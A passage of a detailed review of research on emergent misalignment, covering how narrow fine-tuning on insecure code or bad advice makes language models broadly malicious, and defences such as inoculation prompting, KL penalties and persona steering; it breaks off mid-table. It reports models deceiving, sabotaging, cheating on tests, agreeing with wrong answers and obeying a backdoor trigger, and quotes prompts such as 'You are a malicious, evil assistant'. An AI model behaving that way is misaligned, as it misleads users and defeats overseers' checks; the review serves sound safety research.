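Both characters are equally likely to write the insecure code, so the last fraction is 1, and training on more flawed programs doesn't change the odds between them. Earlier training set those odds in the villain's favour, because human writing has many all-round villains and very few people who are kind and honest except when writing Python. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and Evans accepts that the explanation is incomplete, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

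Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in text. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models, to see which changed the answers.

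OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes ten features that had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire, so the character isn't always simply evil. The reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

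Later work supports this account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training on bad advice also weakens a feature linked to the normal assistant, and that restoring this feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

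Steering experiments like these show that a feature can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning might cause it in some other way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly by blocking a small set of character-related directions inside a model throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

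*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. On that view, the model misbehaves more because it can't reliably maintain the assistant character than because it has adopted a villainous one.

### Does bad character spread further than bad advice?

If the character matters most, training on answers that display a character should change behaviour more widely than training on answers that are only wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil character. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and separately on the incorrect advice that Wang and colleagues had used.

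Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment, including on other subjects, than training on the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The models trained on evil answers also kept nearly all their general knowledge, while the others lost some. This is good evidence that broad misalignment doesn't require a loss of competence.

It is weaker evidence about the original puzzle, because the evil answers already displayed malice and the models only had to extend it to other subjects. The models in OpenAI's experiments generalised further, from mistakes about cars to suggestions of bank robbery. Su and colleagues' two models barely generalised in this way.

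### The parallel with the propensity inference

This explanation closely resembles the propensity inference, in which a juror concludes from a defendant's past theft that he has a bad character, and from his character that he committed a murder. Similarly, training on insecure code makes a malicious character more likely, and that character then shows up in the model's answers about history or money. Both conclusions go well beyond the evidence but have some statistical support.

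The parallel breaks down because a juror can be mistaken about a defendant's character, whereas fine-tuning creates the character it seems to infer.

A juror can also notice the inference and refuse to act on it, which is what a judge asks for in a limiting instruction. In fine-tuning, each update only lowers the loss on the current examples, and no step requires the model to state a conclusion about its own character that it could then reject, so "inference" is only a loose description of what happens.

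### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A developer might want a model that gives bad medical advice, perhaps to test medical students, but behaves normally otherwise. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to make one and found it surprisingly difficult. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions.

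A further experiment mixed good advice on other subjects into the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The broad misalignment disappeared when there were twelve good examples for every bad one, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Adding good examples was never enough to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine.

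A direct penalty on change elsewhere did produce it. The group wrote good and bad answers to questions on other subjects, and during training compared the fine-tuned model's predictions on them with those of the original model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as they differ. Training then minimised

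total loss = loss on bad medical advice + *λ* × KL divergence on other subjects

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The best models gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the narrow solution exists, and a model can perform it at least as often as the broad one. The group compared the two in three ways.

Efficiency means achieving a low loss with a small change to the model. The researchers measured the size of the change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of the added numbers. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

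Stability means that small disturbances do little harm. If *x* is the learned change and *y* is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *ε* *y*

When *ε* is 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80 per cent of the original change and adds 60 per cent of the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level.

Finally, the group took narrow models, removed the penalty and carried on training with the same medical examples. The models became broadly misaligned.

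A model trained to meet an extra requirement will usually fit the original examples less well, so the higher loss alone is not surprising. The return to broad misalignment is more informative, because training would have stayed at the narrow solution after the penalty was removed if that solution had been a separate low point in the loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives by varying the learning schedule, and found no strong runs that were better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss.

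Why should the general solution fit medical examples better, when the narrow one only has to add "if the question is medical"? One hypothesis is that the condition sometimes fails, and log loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a generally bad model gives the right token (here, a bad answer) a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model does the same on 99 per cent of questions, but fails to recognise the other 1 per cent as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is

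0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 6.91 ≈ 0.75

One failure in a hundred has raised the loss by about 9 per cent. One objection is that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so they could treat every doubtful case as medical without becoming malicious about politics. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives the group's later conclusion that training finds the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser to learn.

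### What a constraint has to do

The penalty experiment suggests what any successful constraint on training must achieve. Write *L* for a solution's loss on the training examples and *C* for how much it changes the model elsewhere. The narrow solution has the lower total loss only if

*L*(narrow) + *λC*(narrow) < *L*(broad) + *λC*(broad)

Ordinary fine-tuning sets *λ* to zero, so training favours the broad solution because its *L* is lower. Leaving other subjects out of the training data doesn't discourage the broad solution, because nothing in the loss penalises it. Evans says that every example in the insecure-code data supports general misalignment and none opposes it.

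The penalty also has to be strong enough. With a smaller *λ*, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. Training had suppressed the broad tendency without replacing it.

### How large and how coherent is the effect?

Some researchers think emergent misalignment is less general than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs than the same models trained on secure code. Three others did in only one run. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

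They also found that misalignment appeared late. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before its general behaviour became significantly worse, so they blamed training that continues too long. This conflicts with Evans's account, in which insecure code and misaligned answers increase together and the model visibly diverges from the secure-code model very early. The accounts may differ partly because a significance test can miss a small early change.

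Medical advice fits Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation poorly. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. Stopping training early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of what the models had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that many of their test questions concern safety and harm, as the medical examples did. Some of the misalignment they measured may therefore be behaviour the models were taught rather than behaviour that spread from the training.

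*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it brittle. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, though differences in answer length explained most of the recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

The most careful comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items, leaving out any from the training subject. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

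shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model behaves badly every time.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
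| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size made no clear difference here, although these models are all smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found most susceptible. Ministral's score is probably too high, because fine-tuning also made it less capable.

Models with identical scores on the original eight questions often differed considerably in which behaviours had worsened. Averaged over all the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those eight questions, but it increased discrimination by 0.18. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning simply turns up one general "evil" setting, though Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of characters.

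The two newest models were the least affected, but neither result shows that newer models are immune. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect this was due to their training method. The small add-on sets of weights they trained reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than the weaker GPT-4o, but both are now far behind the company's best models. Evans told Qureshi in mid-2026 that researchers don't yet understand how the effect varies with a model's strength. He saw no sign that stronger models avoid it, and expected them to do more damage when it happens because they are better at deception and sabotage.

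## Can an instruction placed in the training data block the generalisation?

Rewording the requests in the training data can stop insecure code from making a model broadly misaligned, even if the code stays the same. Evans and colleagues found this in a control for their original experiment, where the answers contained the same flaws but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class on secure programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test on GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, though prompts resembling the training examples could still produce some.

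The new requests change what the flawed code implies about whoever wrote it. A helpful assistant wouldn't hide a security hole in a novice's program, but it might well write the same code for a teacher. A helpful character is now about as likely as a malicious one to produce the training data, so the data are no longer evidence that the character is malicious.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the models still learned the narrow habit, writing insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had needed to add a penalty to the loss to get a similar result with bad medical advice.

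### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed it independently and published on the same day, in a paper with the same main title. The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the unwanted trait that the training examples would teach.
2. Write a short instruction that asks for this trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
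3. Add the instruction to the training examples, leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

This is the reverse of a judge's limiting instruction, because the prompt requests the unwanted trait instead of forbidding it.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and then gave it ordinary questions in English. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

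They then used the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on simple tasks, and the unpopular tastes Woodruff had collected. Misaligned answers became very rare in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour from their training, even without the prompt.

On the insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error worked about as well as the one about malice. A placebo with very similar wording, which said only that users often ask for code, gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

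The instruction may also need to fit the whole dataset. In another experiment, half the examples contained insecure code and a trigger phrase, and the other half contained secure code and no trigger. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when it sees an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from working later. A prompt that called the assistant evil without this condition was much less effective, perhaps because it was wrong about half the data. However, Wichers and colleagues found that their prompts worked on a mixture of cheating and honest code even when they added the request to cheat to both. The two groups discussed this conflict in the comments on their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, but did not resolve it.

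### Learning a skill from flawed examples

Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could still learn something useful from examples with an unwanted trait. For each of four kinds of training data, they tried several prompts and measured how strongly each one brought out the trait before training. They then compared this with how well training with the prompt kept the model from learning the trait. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first measurement predicted the second perfectly.

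| Training data | Skill to learn | Trait to avoid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Writing Python code | Code that passes only the test shown | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Rating how positive a review is | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisor problems | Solving the problem | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
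| Replies from a Reddit debating forum | Persuasive writing | Abuse | 0.69 |

With a suitable prompt, the method reduced the unwanted trait in all four cases without much loss of skill. In the programming case, every solution in the training data cheated by returning the exact value that the visible test expected. Yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen2-7B wrote more correct programs after this training than before. It was a base model, so it probably learned to follow instructions and format code from the same cheating examples.

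The researchers also compared inoculation with the more obvious approach of training on the flawed data unchanged and forbidding the behaviour afterwards. For the programming model, they added an instruction such as "Write a general solution to the problem" during testing. Every inoculation prompt they tried on the programming data worked better. In the mathematics experiment, the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

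Small changes in wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the mathematics model much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues similarly found that, with the insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

Both groups fine-tuned their models on written examples, whereas Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had used inoculation in reinforcement learning, on the programming tasks where its model had learned to cheat. According to The Decoder, Anthropic changed the system prompt during training to present this cheating as allowed. The model could still cheat, but according to Dubiński and colleagues its broader misalignment fell substantially. They add that Anthropic has used the method in its production training.

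In reinforcement learning, a general permission to cheat seems to be enough, whereas fine-tuning on written examples works best with a prompt that describes the exact form of cheating. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out this difference and notes that a specific prompt requires the developer to know how the model will cheat. The difference makes sense if a prompt protects against the generalisation by making the training answers likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces each answer with the permission in its prompt, so the permission covers whatever form of cheating it finds. Written examples come from another source, so the cheating in them may still be unlikely under a vague prompt, and training then has to teach it to the model.

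### Explaining the trait away

Both groups think the instruction works by "explaining away" the trait. If the prompt already makes the bad answer likely, training has little left to change.

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the token in the training example has probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p* and

push on that token's logit = 1 − *p*

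The push is the size of the gradient for that logit. Suppose a token that introduces a security flaw has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request, so the push is 0.98. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 0.90, it reduces the push to 0.10, about a tenth as strong.

The difference adds up over training. Suppose training raises the token's probability to 0.95. In log odds, this is a rise of 6.8 from a starting point of 0.02, but only 0.7 from 0.90. If all of the smaller rise carried over to requests without the instruction, the probability of the flaw on those requests would go from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent, whereas ordinary training would have taken it to 95 per cent.

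Wichers and colleagues put the same idea into a formula that applies to any measurable trait:

change without the instruction = *k* × (level in the training examples − level the instruction elicits before training)

Here *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over when the instruction is absent. Estimates of *k* for GPT-4.1 mini, across 32 combinations of traits, training data and prompts, were usually close to 1.

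The formula also predicts when a wanted trait will be lost. In one test, the training answers were playful and brief, and the prompt asked for brevity. The model learned to be playful but stayed almost as long-winded as before. In another, the answers were empathetic and playful, and the prompt asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt already accounted for both.

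Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by creating an association from scratch. They taught a small Qwen model to speak German when its system prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers alone. When the prompt in this second round was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German even as Bob, but when it was "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt had no such effect on a model that had skipped the first round. The words "You are Alice" don't mention German, so they could only have helped because the model had learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters gave more mixed results. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was less effective than a direct request for capitals.

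Some results don't fit this account, under which a prompt that doesn't elicit a trait before training should do nothing. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on the base Qwen model made it cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. In Mixtral, another model, an example of cheating in the prompt also failed to elicit the trait but protected well against it.

The arithmetic also gives the total push on a token but not which trait that push will strengthen. Models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt still wrote insecure code without it. If the prompt had made the flawed code nearly certain, they should not have learned the habit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt accounted for the malice but not the flaws, so the model still learned the flaws. That is plausible, but the formula for a single token can't show it.

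### How much comes from changing the prompt?

A model may also learn to show a trait only when its prompt contains something that was present in training. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, because removing it makes the test less like the training data. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven experiments based on those of the two original groups.

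Irrelevant prompts suppressed trained traits in some experiments. When a Qwen model was trained to be both French-speaking and playful, irrelevant sentences in the prompt partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. In an experiment with insecure code, emergent misalignment fell considerably when the model was trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant", though neither prompt mentions malice. But in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more.

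Riché and Warncke then replaced the inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model could not rely on one fixed sentence. This often restored the wanted trait, but in most experiments it restored the unwanted one too. When the training data was insecure code, paraphrasing removed all the protection. The fixed prompt describing general misalignment had failed on this data even before paraphrasing, although Tan and colleagues had found that such a prompt worked.

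These experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and only one training run for each result, so some of the differences may be noise. They still show that a lower score after inoculation is weak evidence of explaining away unless the researchers also test irrelevant prompts. Tan and colleagues tested such prompts on the insecure code. Wichers and colleagues also tested unrelated instructions, which worked much less well than real inoculation prompts. Some of the effect therefore depends on what the prompt asks for. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much, and think the share varies a lot between experiments.

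### When the training instruction forbids the behaviour

A developer might prefer to write "Never write insecure code" above the flawed examples. This would probably make things slightly worse. If the prohibition lowers the probability of the flaw from 0.02 to 0.001, the first push toward the flaw rises only from 0.98 to 0.999, but the log odds must rise by 9.9 instead of 6.8 to reach a probability of 0.95. The training answers also break the instruction every time, so each update makes the model more likely to disobey it. The flawed answers still have the lowest loss when the prompt prohibits them.

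Results from Anthropic's reinforcement learning give some support to this prediction. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against cheating made the models more likely to sabotage and lie. Training still rewarded successful cheating, so a model that cheated under the prohibition was rewarded for breaking a rule. In a related case study cited by Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues found that models cheated more after training on data stripped of the context that explained and excused the behaviour.

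Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, come closest to a controlled test. They used six pairs of traits, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. Most training examples showed both traits, and 5 per cent were clean, showing only the wanted one. The researchers put an inoculation prompt on the mixed examples. They gave the clean ones various prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, including some that told the model not to show it. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training.

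This method, called stratified inoculation, reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did in all six cases, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated them just as often but added the inoculation prompt to every example, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with stratified inoculation.

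They then replaced some of the clean answers with mixed ones without changing the prompts, so that some bad answers now followed instructions not to give them. The unwanted trait spread much more widely. The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, did little harm. A developer who can't tell whether an example is clean should therefore use the inoculation prompt for it.

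A prohibition in the training data can help if the answers that follow it comply, because the model is then trained on examples of compliance. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition, since some of the clean examples had neutral or irrelevant prompts instead. A proper test would train one model on bad examples with a prohibition and another on the same examples with no instruction.

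In one odd case, a prompt expressing the opposite attitude did block a learned preference. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and trained a second copy on the lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this increase, while one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls, so we can infer little from this about prohibitions on behaviour such as writing insecure code.

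In reinforcement learning, a model can write an answer under one prompt and then be updated as if it had written it under another, a method called recontextualisation. The first prompt could forbid cheating, which should make cheating rarer, and the second could permit it, so that the model learns less from any cheating that still occurs. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues used recontextualisation to reduce specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

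### What inoculation costs

Wanted traits can disappear along with unwanted ones, as empathy did when the prompt asked for playfulness. In their first experiment, Tan and colleagues found that asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capital letters less well, and they don't know why. Riché and Warncke found that a single fixed prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait in two of their tests.

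The developer also has to know what to ask for, which would be hard with the 90 harmless facts that together fitted Adolf Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues tried a vague prompt on that dataset, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same answer format as the training data. The prompt almost eliminated this in most of the ten training runs, though one run failed completely. Excluding that run, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 11 to 6 per cent. A vague prompt can therefore help, but it may prevent the most obvious symptom better than the general change in character.

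*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before training, prompts asking for bad medical advice or for general misalignment often failed to elicit either, perhaps because the models refused. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which the researchers found by testing ten paraphrases, worked better. If explaining away is the main mechanism, a model's existing safety training can interfere with inoculation, because a prompt that the model refuses to follow doesn't make the bad answer more likely.

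Inoculation may also become less effective with longer training, as Wichers and colleagues found in early tests on the programming and Reddit data. In two of the six models they tested, it also made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asked for it directly.

When an unwanted behaviour becomes rarer, an equally useless one may replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* returns to the greatest common divisor problems with a test designed to rule out shortcuts. Inoculation prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 55.3 points for one prompt. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 per cent of responses. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree and then kept the user's wrong figure. The earlier experiment measured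 how often a model confirmed a wrong answer, so a refusal would have looked like an improvement.

### Combining it with better pretraining

Inoculation is applied during fine-tuning, whereas alignment pretraining selects the text a base model first learns from, so that it starts with better expectations of how an AI behaves. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests the two together on three models with 6.9 billion weights each, two with alignment pretraining and one trained on unfiltered text. After narrow fine-tuning without inoculation, rates of emergent misalignment were between 6.6 and 7.3 per cent. A strong inoculation prompt lowered them to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in all three models.

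The two methods did not interfere with each other, but the better pretraining added no visible protection. The three models were about equally misaligned without inoculation, and inoculation brought the rate close to zero in all of them. A harder test might show a difference, since rates this low can't differ much.

The same study also has evidence on how inoculation works. Prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the researchers used the inoculation prompt again during testing. If the model had only learned to misbehave whenever it saw that prompt, it should have lost its protection.

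## Can constraints on the training process itself do better?

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that brings out the unwanted trait, and small changes in wording can ruin the protection. Developers can instead constrain the training itself by penalising changes to the model, adding other examples, or altering the model's internal calculations while it learns. In direct comparisons, some of these constraints have suppressed unwanted traits better than an inoculation prompt. But the more strongly most of them suppress the trait, the more they block what the training was supposed to teach.

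### Five constraints

A KL penalty raises the loss as a model's predictions move away from those of the original model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used one to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the unwanted trait, as long as the original model was acceptable. But the developer does have to choose the text on which to compare the two models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used text on subjects other than medicine, whereas Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used the training examples. A company could use the training examples in this way with any data its customers upload, but the penalty would then directly discourage the model from learning what that data is meant to teach.

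Data mixing adds ordinary, well-behaved examples to the training set. A generally malicious assistant fits these badly, so its total loss rises. Random examples require no knowledge of the trait. Kaczér and colleagues also tried choosing the examples by a score:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of an aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

A high score means a helpful assistant would readily write the answer and a malicious one would not. The developer needs some misaligned models to calculate the score, but those models can come from other subjects.

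Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the model from using the unwanted concept while it learns. *Inoculation Adapters* describes the original procedure. The researcher fine-tunes a model once, finds the main directions in which its activations (the internal numbers for each token) have changed, and has a person or another model judge which directions represent the concept. Fine-tuning then starts again with those directions removed. If *h* is the activations and *q* is one such direction, with length 1, then

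*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *q*) *q*

Strengthening the concept can no longer lower the loss, so training does not push the model to strengthen it. The method depends on someone recognising the concept inside the model.

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the trait during training. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait:

1. Have the model answer questions under a prompt that asks for the trait and under a neutral prompt.
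2. Average its activations over each set of answers, and subtract the neutral average from the other to get the vector *v*.
3. During fine-tuning, add the vector at one layer for every token, so that *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
4. Leave the vector out when people use the model.

The developer has to be able to name the trait and get the model to display it at least some of the time.

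An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains on examples showing only the unwanted trait. It stays attached but frozen, supplying the trait, while a second adapter learns from the real training data. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second. This method requires examples of the trait, which can come from a different subject, but no prompt that elicits it.

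### The cost to a harmless trait

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the drawbacks of suppression. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, and GPT-4.1-mini then rated how evil the model's answers to new questions were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, in which the prompt for each example was drawn at random from a small bank. A larger bank gave weaker protection.

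To compare the two methods at similar strengths, they rewrote every malicious answer in capital letters. A selective method should block the malice but let the model learn the capitals. With no defence, the evil score was 91.9 and 99.4 per cent of letters were capitals. Three inoculation prompts lowered the score to 31.5, but the share of capitals fell to 54.8 per cent. Steering at a strength of 2 gave a score of 37.5, with 50.8 per cent capitals. Both methods reduced the harmless capitals by about half and left over a third of the original evil score.

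Other strengths gave these results on a second set of questions:

| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Ten inoculation prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five inoculation prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three inoculation prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One inoculation prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
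| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Steering preserved more of the capitals when the aim was a modest reduction in the evil score. It cut the score to about 61 with almost no loss of capitals, whereas using five inoculation prompts to get the same result reduced capitals by 16 points. But no setting of either method brought the score below 30 while keeping even a quarter of the capitals.

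The loss of capitals also depends on the training settings. A single prompt used only to request capitals, with no mention of malice, cut the evil score by 82 per cent under the researchers' own settings, but by only 21 per cent under those Tan and colleagues had used for inoculation prompting.

### Would any vector or prompt do?

The protection might have come from adding anything at all during training and then removing it, as Riché and Warncke suspected was the case with inoculation prompts. Grant and colleagues tested this on the malicious answers in normal lettering. The evil score was 91.7 with no defence, 31.6 with three inoculation prompts and 33.3 with steering.

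With a random vector the same size as the evil vector, the score was still 98 per cent of the undefended score, and with a sycophancy vector it was 95 per cent. It was 97 per cent with prompts containing random facts and 95 per cent with neutral instructions. Sycophancy prompts reduced it to 66 per cent on average, but final scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. So the content of the vector or prompt matters, though an inoculation prompt for one trait can sometimes block another.

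Much of the malice that survived either defence was tied to the system prompt used in training. When the researchers tested the models with a different system prompt, the score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points.

The methods differed most on models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 from earlier training and trained it on more malicious answers. With steering, it finished 61 points lower than with no defence, while three inoculation prompts made a difference of 0.7 points. In a milder model that started at 34.3, steering lowered the score to 2.1. Single inoculation prompts lowered it by 8.7 points on average, but training with no defence also lowered it by more than a third of that amount. Inoculation therefore mostly prevents a trait,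 while steering can also remove one.

### What steering does to the gradient

Grant and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradient. For each token, they calculated which way training would move the activations to lower the loss, and measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the evil persona vector. The similarity is positive if training pushes the activations towards the evil vector and negative if it pushes them away.

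On the malicious answers, the average cosine before training was 0.0122 with no defence, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. So inoculation removed most of the push towards evil, while steering reversed it. This fits the results on models that were already malicious, since lowering a trait requires a push away from it.

The reversal follows from how the loss changes as steering gets stronger:

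change in loss per unit of *α* = sum over tokens of (gradient · *v*)

Increasing the vector's strength makes the malicious answers more likely and lowers the loss, up to a strength of 0.75. Beyond that, the vector adds more malice than the answers contain, so the loss rises and training pushes the weights away from malice to compensate. Steering at a strength of 2 raised the average loss from 3.70 to 3.97, yet it protected the model better than weaker steering did. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss to 3.36. "Explaining away" the bad answers could therefore plausibly explain how inoculation works, but it can't fully explain how steering does.

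The researchers altered the push during one pass through the data to check that its direction matters. Forcing it away from evil cut the final score from 90.0 to 0.5, and forcing it towards evil raised it to 96.1. Forcing it towards evil made the model malicious even when it trained on normal answers, with a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

Grant and colleagues caution that the direction of the push can cause or prevent malice but doesn't fully explain either defence. When they deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector, steering became less effective (the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2) but still helped, and inoculation worked as well as before. Deleting it with no defence in place changed almost nothing, so inoculation can't work by bringing the push to zero. Forcing the push towards evil also made the model's answers much less coherent,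 and forcing it in either direction for more than one pass reduced the output to nonsense.

A larger change in the gradient also does not mean better protection. The researchers repeated the measurement for six traits in the same model and for evil in three others, and steering shifted the gradient more than inoculation did every time. But on Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation brought the evil score down to 0.9, while steering brought it down only to 55.8. Steering against hallucination (making up facts) changed the gradient strongly, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

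### Comparing the constraints

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They wanted each model to learn the bad behaviour in its own subject, as a test of whether the constraint blocks learning, but to behave well elsewhere. Averaged over the four datasets, their results were:

| Constraint | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training subject |
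|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
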